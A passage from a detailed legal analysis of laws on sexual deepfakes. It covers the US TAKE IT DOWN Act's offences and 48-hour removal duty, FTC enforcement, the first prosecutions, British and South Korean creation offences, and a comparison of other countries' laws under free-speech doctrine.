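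In the second example case, the man posts the fake nude publicly with the label "AI-generated". His colleague did not consent, the picture has no public importance and it humiliates her, so his best defence is that a labelled picture is not a digital forgery. A reasonable person who views the post "as a whole" will read the label and know that the picture is fake. The Eighth Circuit accepted a similar argument about Minnesota's election law. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill on civil claims that the Senate passed in 2024, expressly treated a labelled fake as a forgery. Congress left that wording out of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a defence lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate.

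Prosecutors have the better argument, at least when the label is a caption. Minnesota's test is whether a reasonable person would believe the fake, while the federal test is how the picture compares with an authentic one. A caption changes what viewers believe without changing how the picture looks. The act also covers psychological harm, which does not depend on deception. A label printed across the picture is harder to dismiss because it changes how the picture looks.

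The man in the first case commits no federal crime because he has not published his fake. The realistic bikini picture in the third case is not intimate under the 2022 definition, so he can post it without breaking the act, even if it distresses his colleague just as much.

The cartoon nude of a head of government, in the fourth case, is plainly distinguishable from a photograph, but a photorealistic version might be a forgery. The public-concern element depends on "what is depicted", and an invented sex scene does not become a matter of public concern just because it shows a public figure. A picture making a recognisable political point would have a stronger claim, and a court would probably interpret the element generously to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment.

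### How removal works

The removal duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for their users' content, such as social networks and video-sharing sites. It also covers any site that publishes NCII as a regular part of its business. Congress exempted internet access providers, email, and sites that mainly offer material they choose themselves, such as a newspaper with a comment section. The FTC, which enforces the duty, includes messaging and gaming platforms in its guidance. Services with end-to-end encryption cannot read their users' messages, so they would have to rely on a recipient to show them the image.

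The person depicted, or someone they authorise, starts the process with a written request. It must include a signature, contact details, enough information for the platform to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it is not consensual. The request should also include any relevant information that helps the platform check this. The person does not have to swear to the claim, obtain a court order or have an account. The FTC advises platforms to let people report an image directly from where it appears.

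Once a platform receives a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC says victims do not need to report each copy. A platform can search for copies by comparing hashes, which are digital fingerprints computed from files. An ordinary hash changes if someone crops the picture, but a perceptual hash can still detect many altered versions. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), it is unclear how much searching is reasonable. An altered version also may not count as "identical", so the victim may have to report it separately.

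A platform that does not reasonably comply faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC usually has no authority over non-profit organisations, but Congress extended its powers to cover them for this purpose. Platforms face much less risk for removing too much. A platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith when the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

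### Whether the removal duty covers fakes

The criminal part of the act refers to "digital forgeries" as well as "intimate visual depictions", but the removal duty mentions only intimate visual depictions. If Congress meant two different things by the two terms, platforms would have to remove real images but could leave fakes up. The Congressional Research Service sets out this reading and a more natural one, in which the removal duty covers fakes too. The act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and it uses the word "authentic" in the titles of the offences on real images, which would be unnecessary if "intimate visual depiction" already excluded fakes.

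The FTC has adopted the second reading. *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (FTC, 2026) says the duty covers images "real or fake". Judges would not have to follow the FTC on this, just as they do not have to follow the FCC on the meaning of "artificial". But the act's full name refers to "Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites", and it would be strange if the part dealing with websites ignored deepfakes.

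If "intimate visual depiction" already includes fabricated images, the removal duty might cover fakes too crude for the criminal offence, because only the definition of a digital forgery requires a fake to be indistinguishable from the real thing. The duty also has no exception for matters of public concern. The head of government in the fourth case could therefore ask a platform to remove the cartoon, even though the artist had committed no crime. The platform could reply that a drawing is not a depiction of the person in the sense the Act requires, but it would have only two days to decide and could be fined if it was wrong.

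The labelled post is a simpler case. The colleague can ask for its removal because she did not agree to it, and on the FTC's reading the label makes no difference. She also does not have to show harm, so she can get the picture removed even if a prosecutor could not convict the man who posted it.

### The British duty

The UK Parliament added a take-down duty to the Online Safety Act in 2026. When ministers announced the plan that February, they also set a 48-hour limit. They wanted victims to report an image only once to have it removed from several services, and services to block new uploads of it. The American duty applies separately to each platform, so a victim must send a request to every site where the image appears. The FTC encourages platforms to share hashes through services such as StopNCII.org, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require it.

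The British rules have a firmer basis for removing fakes than the American act, because the English offence of sharing intimate images expressly covers fakes. The Online Safety Act already required services to consider freedom of expression and to let users complain if a service wrongly removes their posts as illegal. The American act gives the person who posted the image no right to object.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The maximum for a company with the equivalent of $1 billion in revenue would be about $100 million. The FTC would have to establish nearly 1,900 violations to reach that amount. Large platforms therefore risk a larger penalty from Ofcom for a single serious failure than from the FTC, whose penalties become heavy only if a platform ignores many requests.

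### The criminal part under the First Amendment

The act applies only to sexual or nude images, which makes it content-based, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service counts six states whose highest courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images. Like those laws, the federal offence requires knowing publication and an identifiable victim, and it excludes matters of public concern.

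The comparison is strongest for real images, where the act also requires that the accused knew or should have known of a reasonable expectation of privacy. The act cannot require this for a fake, so the government would have to justify the forgery offence by the injury to the person depicted. The act's drafting supports that argument because prosecutors must prove that the accused intended or caused harm. This requirement also helps distinguish the offence from the ban on harmless lies that the Supreme Court struck down in *Alvarez*. The act covers only realistic fakes, which excludes most caricature.

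The government's case would be weakest against a defendant who meant no harm and caused a public figure some distress. In *Falwell*, the Supreme Court refused to let distress alone justify damages for a cruel parody. A judge could acquit the defendant in such a prosecution, or limit how the offence applies, without striking down the whole act.

### The case against 48-hour removal

The state rulings are much less useful for assessing the removal duty. Those cases required a jury to find that the accused had broken the law, whereas a platform must act on a private person's statement, without a hearing. It faces a fine only if it keeps the image up. Critics expect platforms to remove nearly everything people report, including lawful pornography, journalism and political art, because checking a request costs money and refusing one risks a fine.

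American copyright law shows that Congress could have done more to prevent false removal requests. A copyright owner's agent must state under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act for the owner. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages, and the user who posted the material can send a counter-notice to have it restored. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has none of these safeguards. A politician could describe an embarrassing picture as intimate and non-consensual, and the platform might remove it before anyone examined the claim closely. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that he planned to use the bill himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". He may have been joking, but the remark illustrates critics' concern that politicians could use the law to remove unflattering material.

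In a law review note, Greeno (2025) welcomes the act but thinks its wording is ambiguous and its exceptions too few. Greeno proposes small changes to answer the free-speech objections and help the act survive a constitutional challenge.

Supporters reply that removal must be fast because strangers can copy an image to dozens of sites in the time it takes to hire a lawyer. Before the act, many platforms kept a reported image visible while they decided what to do. The duty also covers a narrow class of material, and wrongly removing a nude for a few days usually does less damage than wrongly leaving one up. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls the act "an important step", according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*.

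This is a good argument for removing images quickly, but not for leaving out an appeal, as Congress did. Platforms could hide an image within 48 hours and restore it later if the request proved false. A court looking for a less restrictive way to protect victims would probably consider this option first.

Platforms could also rely on Section 230, which defeated California's law on removing election deepfakes. Congress, unlike a state, can override Section 230, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not mention the conflict. The FTC would therefore have to argue that the new removal duty implicitly limits Section 230. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges, so a platform that knowingly published a forgery could itself be prosecuted.

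No court appears to have ruled on a constitutional challenge to the act by late 2026. A challenge to the removal duty may take the longest to reach a judge, because users usually cannot sue a platform for removing their posts, and platforms have little reason to go to court over a user's nude picture unless the FTC tries to fine them.

### The first prosecutions

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the act. From December 2024 to June 2025 he harassed at least six women with threats and nude images, some real and some made with AI, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. He sent fake sexual videos of one woman to her co-workers. He also made sexual images of boys from his community and posted abuse material online. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing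 obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries.

That September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The forgery offence carries at most two years, so most of the sentence was for his other crimes. Prosecutors could have charged him with cyberstalking without the new act. One woman had noticed that the fakes looked glossy and mismatched, but because he pleaded guilty, no judge had to decide whether they were indistinguishable from real pictures.

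Two cases in New York depend much more on the act. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, with publishing forgeries on adult websites. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleges that Shannon posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, including political figures, and that Hernandez posted about 113 albums showing about 50 women. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

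Hernandez's case could test the definition of a forgery. Prosecutors say his albums contained ordinary pictures that changed into nude or sexual ones, and Beck reports that some began as graduation photographs from a high school yearbook. A viewer who sees a clothed graduate become nude can tell that the sequence is artificial, even if the final picture looks real. Hernandez therefore has a plausible defence if a court considers the whole sequence, but probably not if it considers only the final picture.

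The Justice Department has also used the act against websites. In June 2026 it announced that it had seized two sites with fake nudes of politicians, journalists, athletes and other famous women, after a tip from the Italian authorities. French police arrested a man in Nice who had allegedly helped run them. Both sites had the word "fake" in their names, so the department evidently thinks the act can cover images that are openly presented as fake. In a statement in the Council of Europe's *United States, Italy and France*, a senior official described the aim as upholding "basic principles of consent and human dignity" and did not mention deception.

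State prosecutors have also taken down sites. In September 2026, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced that his office had seized 12 celebrity deepfake sites with sexual images of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*).

All these cases involve people or sites that published fakes on a large scale or harassed victims persistently. Beck doubts that the act will do as much about a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images of one person. Such cases attract less attention from federal investigators, and a two-year maximum sentence gives prosecutors little reason to prioritize them.

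### What the FTC has done

The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The week before, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline. The agency also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or offer no way to make them (FTC, 2026).

On 20 May the FTC warned 12 websites that offer nudification tools. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the agency did not name the sites publicly. The FTC (2026) letter says staff had reason to believe that each site was a covered platform with no process for requesting removal, but that the agency had made no formal finding. It gave the sites 48 hours to contact the agency about their plans to comply.

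The letters show the limits of using a removal duty against the makers of these tools. A site could add a request form, remove the images that victims find, and keep producing new ones for its customers. The duty also applies only to images published on the site, so it does not help a woman if a customer has downloaded and kept her picture.

As of late 2026, the FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the act. In September it was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). The lack of lawsuits could mean the large platforms are complying, investigations take time, or few victims know where to complain.

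### Little evidence on removal

Nobody outside the platforms can say how many images they have removed under the act. It does not require companies to publish figures, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to include removal requests in the transparency reports that many already issue. Useful figures would include how many requests each platform received, how many it rejected and how often it missed the deadline. Wrongful removals would be harder to count because the act gives users no right of appeal.

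Indicator found that Reddit lets people report fake pornography through the same process as real intimate images. Instagram's reporting screen linked to a separate form outside the app, but only in a small note at the bottom that a distressed person could easily miss.

Sites that specialise in this material are a more serious problem. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one site that did not appear to honour removal requests under either copyright law or the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Another generally seemed to comply and kept a growing list of people and companies that had asked it not to host their material. This was before the May deadline, so the first site may have changed since. But the FTC can fine a site only if it can find the owner and collect the money, which may be impossible if the owner is anonymous and abroad.

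### Suing the person responsible

The act does not let victims sue. Since 2022, a separate federal law has let people sue anyone who discloses their intimate images knowing that they did not consent, or recklessly ignoring whether they did. A successful claimant can recover either actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs, and can ask a judge to order the defendant to stop disclosing the images.

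It is unsettled whether the claim under the 2022 law covers fakes. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that the TAKE IT DOWN Act helps both sides. Defendants can say that Congress treated forgeries as separate and chose not to add them to the 2022 law. Victims can say that Congress defined a forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction," the term the 2022 law uses. The first court to decide this will also influence the dispute over the removal duty, which depends on the same definition.

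The DEFIANCE Act would end the uncertainty by giving victims of sexual deepfakes their own federal claim. The Senate passed a version in 2024, but the House did not act on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version by unanimous consent in January 2026. The new version would set damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Like the pending bills on AI fraud, it will lapse if the House does not pass it before this Congress ends.

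Until Congress settles the matter, many victims will depend on state law. Ballotpedia, which tracks American legislation, counted 48 states with laws on sexual deepfakes in August 2026. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) had reported 63 laws in 44 states that February. These laws vary widely, and a state may punish the person who shares a fake without giving the victim a right to sue.

Some states have their own removal rules. A 2024 California law requires social media platforms to provide an accessible way to report such images. That same year, New York let victims ask a court to order a website to remove an image permanently. This answers the critics' main objection to the federal duty, because a judge can examine the evidence before anyone has to delete anything. But a victim is unlikely to get an order within 48 hours.

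## Offences of making, requesting or possessing a sexual deepfake

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, like most earlier laws, punishes people who publish sexual deepfakes but not people who only make them. South Korea, England and Wales, and a few other places now punish the makers too, and South Korea also punishes people who only watch them. These laws come closest to policing private thought. A man may legally imagine his colleague naked, or draw her naked and keep the drawing in a drawer.

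The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended against an offence of making sexual deepfakes. *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, by Reece-Greenhalgh, quotes its view that the offence "would be difficult to enforce" and that a sharing offence could deal with the most harmful consequences. The UK Parliament followed this advice in 2023, when it criminalised only sharing the images and threatening to share them, but it made creating them an offence in 2025.

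### South Korea drops the intent to share

In 2020, South Korea made it a crime to edit, combine or process a picture, film or sound recording of a person, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or cause shame. The maximum sentence was five years in prison. Prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the material, so someone who made a sexual deepfake only for himself had a defence. The offence did not cover people who only kept or watched one.

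Two scandals in 2024 made this look inadequate. In May, police announced that they had arrested Seoul National University graduates over sexual deepfakes of dozens of women, many of them fellow students. The fakes had spread on the messaging app Telegram. In August, journalists reported on Telegram chat rooms, sorted by school and university, where members exchanged fakes of classmates, teachers and relatives. Students began checking lists of affected schools to see if theirs was included.

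The National Assembly removed the requirement of intent to distribute that September and raised the maximum sentence for making a fake to seven years in prison. It also made possessing, buying, saving or watching one a crime punishable by up to three years. A late draft would have punished possession and viewing only if the accused acted "knowingly", but legislators deleted the word before the final vote because critics feared that suspects would plead ignorance. Korean criminal law generally requires intent anyway, so a person who opens a file with no idea what it contains should not be guilty.

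The Korean definition depends on what the maker did to a recording of a real person, not on how realistic the result is, so a crude composite can qualify but a pencil drawing does not. This resembles Kirkpatrick's distinction between simulating people and depicting them. The definition also covers sound, so a voice clone of a colleague in a sexual scene can be a crime even without a picture.

### What the Korean figures show

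South Korean police recorded 1,553 deepfake offences in a 2025 crackdown, more than any other kind of online sex crime (Jung, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). More than 90% of the suspects in those cases were in their teens or twenties. A Seoul police investigator said many young suspects had treated the fakes as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise they had committed a serious offence.

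Deepfake offences fell in the six months from 17 November 2025 compared with the same period a year earlier, according to police figures reported by 장 (2026) in *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*. The police credit the stricter law and their own crackdown. They may be right, but the earlier period came soon after the Telegram scandal, when recorded offences had surged, so some decline was likely even without the stricter law.

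South Korea's media regulator, however, had more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos up for review by August 2026, already above the 2025 figure, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). A regulator's caseload can include copies of the same video and material from abroad, so it can grow even while fewer Koreans make fakes. Neither set of figures separates people who only made or watched a fake from those who shared one, so they can't show how often the police use the powers that legislators added in 2024.

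The conduct alleged in one recent case would also have been a crime under the 2020 law. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reports that in September 2026 police arrested an officer from a Seoul station, whom they accuse of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew. Investigators say he also distributed deepfakes on Telegram, and that they found about 2,600 in his possession.

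Possession can be easier for police to prove than sharing because they need only the suspect's phone. To prove who shared an image, they often need data from a foreign company, and foreign platforms answered only 58% of the 26,697 requests that Korean police sent. However, police still need a lawful reason to search the phone, and they rarely have one if the suspect has never shared anything.

### What counts as a purported intimate image

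The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created two offences for England and Wales, which have been in force since 6 February 2026. Section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it a crime to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person if that person does not consent and the maker does not reasonably believe that they do.

A purported intimate image must meet three conditions:

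- It looks like a photograph or film of the person, or seems to contain one, but is wholly or partly fake.
- It appears to show an adult.
- It appears to show the person in an intimate state.

A face swap can therefore qualify even though part of the picture is a real photograph. The definition doesn't mention AI, so someone who makes a convincing composite by hand can also commit the offence. A drawing or an obvious cartoon doesn't appear to be a photograph, so the law doesn't cover most traditional art. If the image appears to show a child, older child-abuse offences with much heavier penalties can apply instead.

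The meaning of "intimate state" comes from section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which Parliament wrote for the sharing offence. It covers sexual acts, anything else a reasonable person would consider sexual, using the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. A body part counts as exposed even if underwear covers it, or if it shows through wet or transparent clothing. It also counts if something other than clothing, such as a black bar or blurring, hides an area no larger than underwear would.

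Section 66D excludes anything, other than breastfeeding, "of a kind ordinarily seen in public". Without this exclusion, a realistic fake of someone sunbathing in a bikini might count as intimate, because a bikini leaves parts of the breasts and buttocks bare. Underwear that covers as much skin probably does count, because people do not ordinarily wear only underwear in public. This distinction makes more sense if the wrong lies in showing someone in a situation that people normally keep private than if it lies in how much of the body a viewer sees.

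The creation offence also excludes editing a photograph of someone if the result shows no intimate body part or act that was missing from the original and adds no other person. A woman's former partner can therefore crop or brighten a nude she sent him without breaking section 66E. If he digitally removes her underwear or adds a man to the scene, the exclusion no longer protects him. Sharing either version without her consent would be a separate crime.

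### Consent, excuses and requests

Whether a belief in consent is reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including anything the maker did to find out whether the person consented. Under section 66G, *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult*, consent can be general or specific, so a performer who has agreed to a series of sexual fakes need not approve each one. But a man who never asked his colleague will struggle to show that he reasonably believed she consented.

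A "reasonable excuse" is also a defence, but the accused must prove it. The act does not define the term, which might cover a police officer handling evidence or a researcher testing whether a filter blocks such images. While the bill was before Parliament, Reece-Greenhalgh reported that attempts to add a similar defence had failed, but the final act includes one. Ministers must publish a review of how the defence works within two years of the offence taking effect.

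Section 66F, *Requesting the creation of purported intimate image of adult*, covers people who ask someone else to make the image. They can commit the offence without an explicit request, by accepting an offer or meeting its conditions. It also covers a request for a particular detail, such as a pose. The crime is complete once the person makes the request, even if nobody produces an image, and wherever in the world the recipient is. Prosecutors can therefore charge a customer in Leeds who commissions a fake from a stranger abroad, even if they never find the stranger.

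Asking a friend to make the image would be a crime even if the friend refused, but the law is less clear when someone types the request into a nudification tool. SWGfL's *The Law and Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Images (‘Deepfakes’)*, a guide from a British online safety charity, lists asking a website as an example of a request. But section 66F covers requests directed or available to "persons", and software is not a person. If the tool works, this hardly matters, because the user has probably created the image himself. If the tool blocks the request, he may have committed neither the requesting nor the creating offence, since English law does not generally punish attempts at crimes that only magistrates can try.

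Both offences carry up to six months in prison and an unlimited fine. For most minor crimes, prosecutors must bring a charge within six months. For these offences, they have up to three years, as long as they act within six months of having enough evidence. This helps victims who discover an image late. A court can also take the image, and any device that holds it, from the offender.

### Why motive dropped out

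England's 2015 law on sharing private sexual images required prosecutors to prove that the accused intended to cause distress. 5KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, explains that people came to see this requirement as an important reason why there were so few prosecutions. Parliament therefore removed the requirement from the basic sharing offence in 2023.

Requiring proof of intent to cause distress would be an even greater obstacle to a creation offence. A man who makes a fake for his own use usually hopes that the woman never finds out, so he can hardly intend to distress her. An earlier government proposal in 2024 relied on motive, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for that year's general election. The new law relies on consent instead, so a man who wanted to humiliate his colleague and a man who was merely curious commit the same crime. A magistrate can still consider motive when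 sentencing.

This has temporarily left English law stricter about some fakes than about real pictures, because the main offences of secretly taking an intimate photograph depend on motive. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of taking such a photograph without consent, but that part of the act was not in force by July 2026.

By late 2026, the press appears not to have reported any prosecution for creating or requesting a purported intimate image. Some may have gone unreported, since journalists attend few hearings in magistrates' courts. Several police investigations into sexual images made with the chatbot Grok stalled because officers could not identify suspects, get data from X or pursue people overseas, according to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Police are unlikely to find many people who kept such images private if they cannot trace those who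 posted them publicly.

The offences do not apply in Scotland or Northern Ireland, although ministers in both have consulted on similar ones.

### How other laws treat making a fake

Other legislatures have chosen different combinations of act and mental element. Bailie gives the maximum sentences in the table, except the EU's minimum standard.

| Law | Forbidden act | Mental element | Maximum prison term |
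|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making, sharing, possessing or watching | Deliberate act; no intent to share needed | 7 years for making, 3 for possessing or watching |
| England and Wales | Making or requesting | Intent, without reasonable belief in consent | 6 months |
| Australia, federal | Transmitting | Knowledge that the person does not consent, or recklessness about it | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made or altered the material |
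| New South Wales | Making or altering images or audio, or threatening to | Deliberate act without consent | 3 years |
| Florida | Making or soliciting; possessing in order to promote | Wilful act; malicious purpose for possession | 5 years |
| Netherlands | Making, possessing or sharing | No motive needed for making | 1 year, or 2 for sharing |
| Canada | Sharing, or in some cases threatening to | Knowledge that the person does not consent, or recklessness about it | 10 years |
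| EU Directive 2024/1385 | Making and then publishing, or threatening to | Intentional act likely to cause serious harm | Set by each country, but at least 1 year |

Australia's federal parliament has wide power over communications but not over crime in general, which helps to explain why the federal offence is based on transmitting a sexual deepfake and treats creating one only as an aggravating factor. State parliaments have passed their own laws on creation. New South Wales law, like South Korea's, covers sexual audio, which English law does not.

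William Yeates, who made and shared explicit AI images of a teenage girl, was the first person sentenced under the Australian federal law, which does not make motive part of the offence. The judge found that he had no malicious motive, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). That finding would have led to an acquittal under a law like Virginia's. In Australia, Yeates received a sentence of two years and three months, but the court released him on a three-year good-behaviour order.

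Canada recently extended its law against sharing real intimate images to cover sexual deepfakes. Canada still does not punish someone who only makes one, even though its maximum sentence for sharing is the longest in the table.

The EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to punish people who make or alter an image so that someone appears to take part in sexually explicit activity, and then make it accessible to the public without consent. A country can comply without punishing people who create such images and keep them private. It may also not have to punish someone who sends a fake to one friend, or who publishes a fake nude that shows no sexual activity. These requirements are a minimum, and the Netherlands already goes further.

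### Stanley, Anderegg and the American home

In the United States, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) is an obstacle to laws that would punish people for making sexual deepfakes in private. Georgia police searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film, and a jury convicted him of possessing them. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity in a shop or cinema, but the court held that a state "has no business telling a man" what he may watch alone at home. Georgia had argued that it was protecting people's minds from the effects of obscenity, and the court rejected the idea that a government may control private thoughts.

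In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the court made an exception for sexual images of real children. It reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect abused children and destroy the market for such images, not to regulate what Osborne thought.

In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, used an AI image generator to make obscene, realistic images of children who do not exist, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring some to a minor. In 2025 a trial judge dismissed the possession charge because of *Stanley* but kept the others. A federal appeals court upheld that decision on 25 August 2026 in an opinion by Judge Lee (2026).

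The government argued that the case differed from *Stanley* because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines. The judges replied that Stanley's films almost certainly had too. The government also argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images and make real victims harder to identify. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, according to the full opinion reproduced in law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

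Lee had misgivings about applying a 2002 ruling to current technology and wrote separately with one colleague to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also argues that the justices need to clarify the law. By late 2026 there was no public sign that the government had asked the Court to hear the case. The other charges against Anderegg remain.

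### What the rulings mean for fakes of real adults

*Anderegg* offers only limited help to someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague. The government conceded that the images in that case showed no actual child, so no identifiable person could complain about them, whereas a deepfake of a colleague depicts a real person. The appeals court noted that the Court in *Ashcroft* had left altered pictures of real children out of its ruling because they affect those children's interests. A state could make a similar argument about adults, and say that it is protecting the woman depicted, as Ohio protected abused children, rather than policing the maker's thoughts.

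That argument has weaknesses. The images in *Osborne* recorded abuse, and demand for them encouraged more of it. A man who turns a colleague's profile picture into a nude has not physically abused her. If nobody else ever sees the image, a court may doubt that the state has a compelling interest in punishing him.

A ban on possession is difficult to defend whether or not the fake is obscene. If the fake is obscene, *Stanley* may protect the man's right to keep it at home. A plain nude probably isn't obscene, so a ban on keeping one would have to pass strict scrutiny.

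A ban on making the image may be easier to defend than a ban on possessing it. The Supreme Court has refused to extend *Stanley* to buying, importing or transporting obscene material, and the trial judge let the production charge against Anderegg stand. But making an image at home is closer to private thought than importing one, and a right to keep an image would offer little protection if the state could punish anyone who made one. The appeals court did not decide whether *Stanley* protects making images at home.

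Of the laws in the table, Florida's is the most open to a free-speech challenge because it allows up to five years in prison for making a fake without sharing it. Its possession offence is easier to defend because prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to promote the image maliciously, so it punishes people for preparing to share.

### Whether making a fake should be a crime

Supporters of creation offences say the wrong is complete before anyone shares the image. Victims' accounts of feeling violated, which Reece-Greenhalgh also mentions, cannot support this claim when the person depicted never finds out. Supporters have to rely in those cases on an argument from autonomy, like those of McGlynn and Toparlak or Kirkpatrick.

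Criminal law sometimes punishes a wrong that the victim knows nothing about. A man who hides a camera in a changing room, for example, commits a crime even if nobody finds it. The comparison with deepfakes shows that a victim's ignorance is no defence, but it does not show that making a deepfake wrongs her, because a hidden camera records what her body actually looks like and a deepfake does not.

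A second argument for these offences is that private images can leak. Someone may steal the phone or hack the account, or the maker may show the picture to a friend, and the woman cannot then get the image back. The argument is sensible, but on its own it would also apply to a man who keeps nude photographs that a former girlfriend sent him. He creates the same risk, and keeping them is generally lawful. The difference is that she agreed to the photographs, so the argument about leaks still depends on consent.

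American courts may be especially unwilling to accept this argument, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar one about later crimes in *Ashcroft*. A state could reply that the later crime here would use the same image against the woman it depicts, a much closer connection than the one the Court rejected.

The objection that these laws police fantasy is strongest against possession and viewing offences. A person who watches a fake that someone else made has not made anything from the victim's picture, yet South Korea can imprison him for up to three years. Supporters can say that viewers give others an audience to make fakes for, much as Ohio argued about buyers. This argument makes sense for paying customers and members of a Telegram group, but it is less persuasive for someone who opens a link once out of curiosity.

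The objection is weaker against the English creation offence, which applies only when someone produces a file that looks like a photograph, not to thoughts, stories or drawings. The file can outlast the fantasy, and other people can mistake it for evidence. But a man who deletes the picture after a minute has still committed the crime, although he leaves little more behind than if he had only imagined it.

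Reece-Greenhalgh worries about teenage boys, who are curious and have easy access to AI, and thinks some of them need education more than punishment. The Korean figures support this concern. In England, however, a boy who makes a sexual fake of a classmate under 18 could already be prosecuted under the laws on child abuse images. The new offence changes his legal position mainly when the person depicted is an adult, such as a teacher. Because the maximum sentence is low, prosecutors also have good reason to consider a warning or education first.

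Detection is the most practical difficulty. Reece-Greenhalgh expects prosecutions mainly when police search a device for another reason or when someone else comes across the images. She also notes that the law does not define "create". Courts have interpreted "making" indecent images of children to include downloading them. But if "creating" means only bringing an image into existence, a suspect can say that a stranger sent it to him, and the police must work out where the file came from. If they can't, he may go free, because England has no offence of simply possessing a sexual deepfake of an adult.

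A law that is rarely enforced can still be useful. A woman who finds fakes of herself on a colleague's laptop can now go to the police without having to prove that he shared them or meant her harm, and a court can take the images away before they leak. Those are reasonable grounds for a minor offence like England's, but they do not justify seven years in prison for someone who has shown the image to nobody. South Korea's seven-year maximum would be easier to defend if it applied only to people who made fakes for others.

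### The private fake, the bikini picture and the cartoon

In the first example case, a man makes a realistic fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself. He commits a crime in England, South Korea, New South Wales, Florida and the Netherlands, although in Florida he would have a serious constitutional defence. He commits no crime under Australian federal law or Canada's sharing offence, and the EU directive does not require member states to punish him. In England, he would still be guilty if he had asked a friend to make the picture and the friend had refused.

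In the third case, he makes a realistic picture of her in a bikini. English law probably does not cover it unless he gives her a sexual pose or makes the fabric transparent, because people ordinarily wear bikinis in public. Florida's law requires nudity or sexual conduct. The result is less certain in South Korea, where the test is whether the picture could arouse sexual desire or cause shame. In a case about secret filming, the country's Supreme Court held that a video of a clothed woman in leggings can meet a similar test.

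In the fourth case, the artist who draws a cartoon nude of a head of government does not commit the English offence, because the cartoon doesn't look like a photograph. South Korean law would not cover a drawing made from scratch either, but it might cover a collage that used a press photograph, however absurd the result.

A photorealistic version is much riskier. The artist would commit the English offence on finishing the picture, before exhibiting it, unless the politician had consented or the artist could prove a reasonable excuse. Section 66E has no exception for satire or matters of public concern, so a court would have to protect political art through the excuse defence. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights strongly protects satire of politicians. English courts must interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention as far as possible, but the artist would have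 to make that argument as a defendant in a criminal trial.

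## Bans on nudification tools, 2026

Laws against making and sharing sexual deepfakes apply to one user at a time. In 2026 legislators also targeted the people who supply the tools. Supplying a nudification tool became a crime in England and Wales in June, a Minnesota ban took effect in August, and an EU ban followed in December. By then a public scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, had drawn attention to the problem.

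### The Grok images

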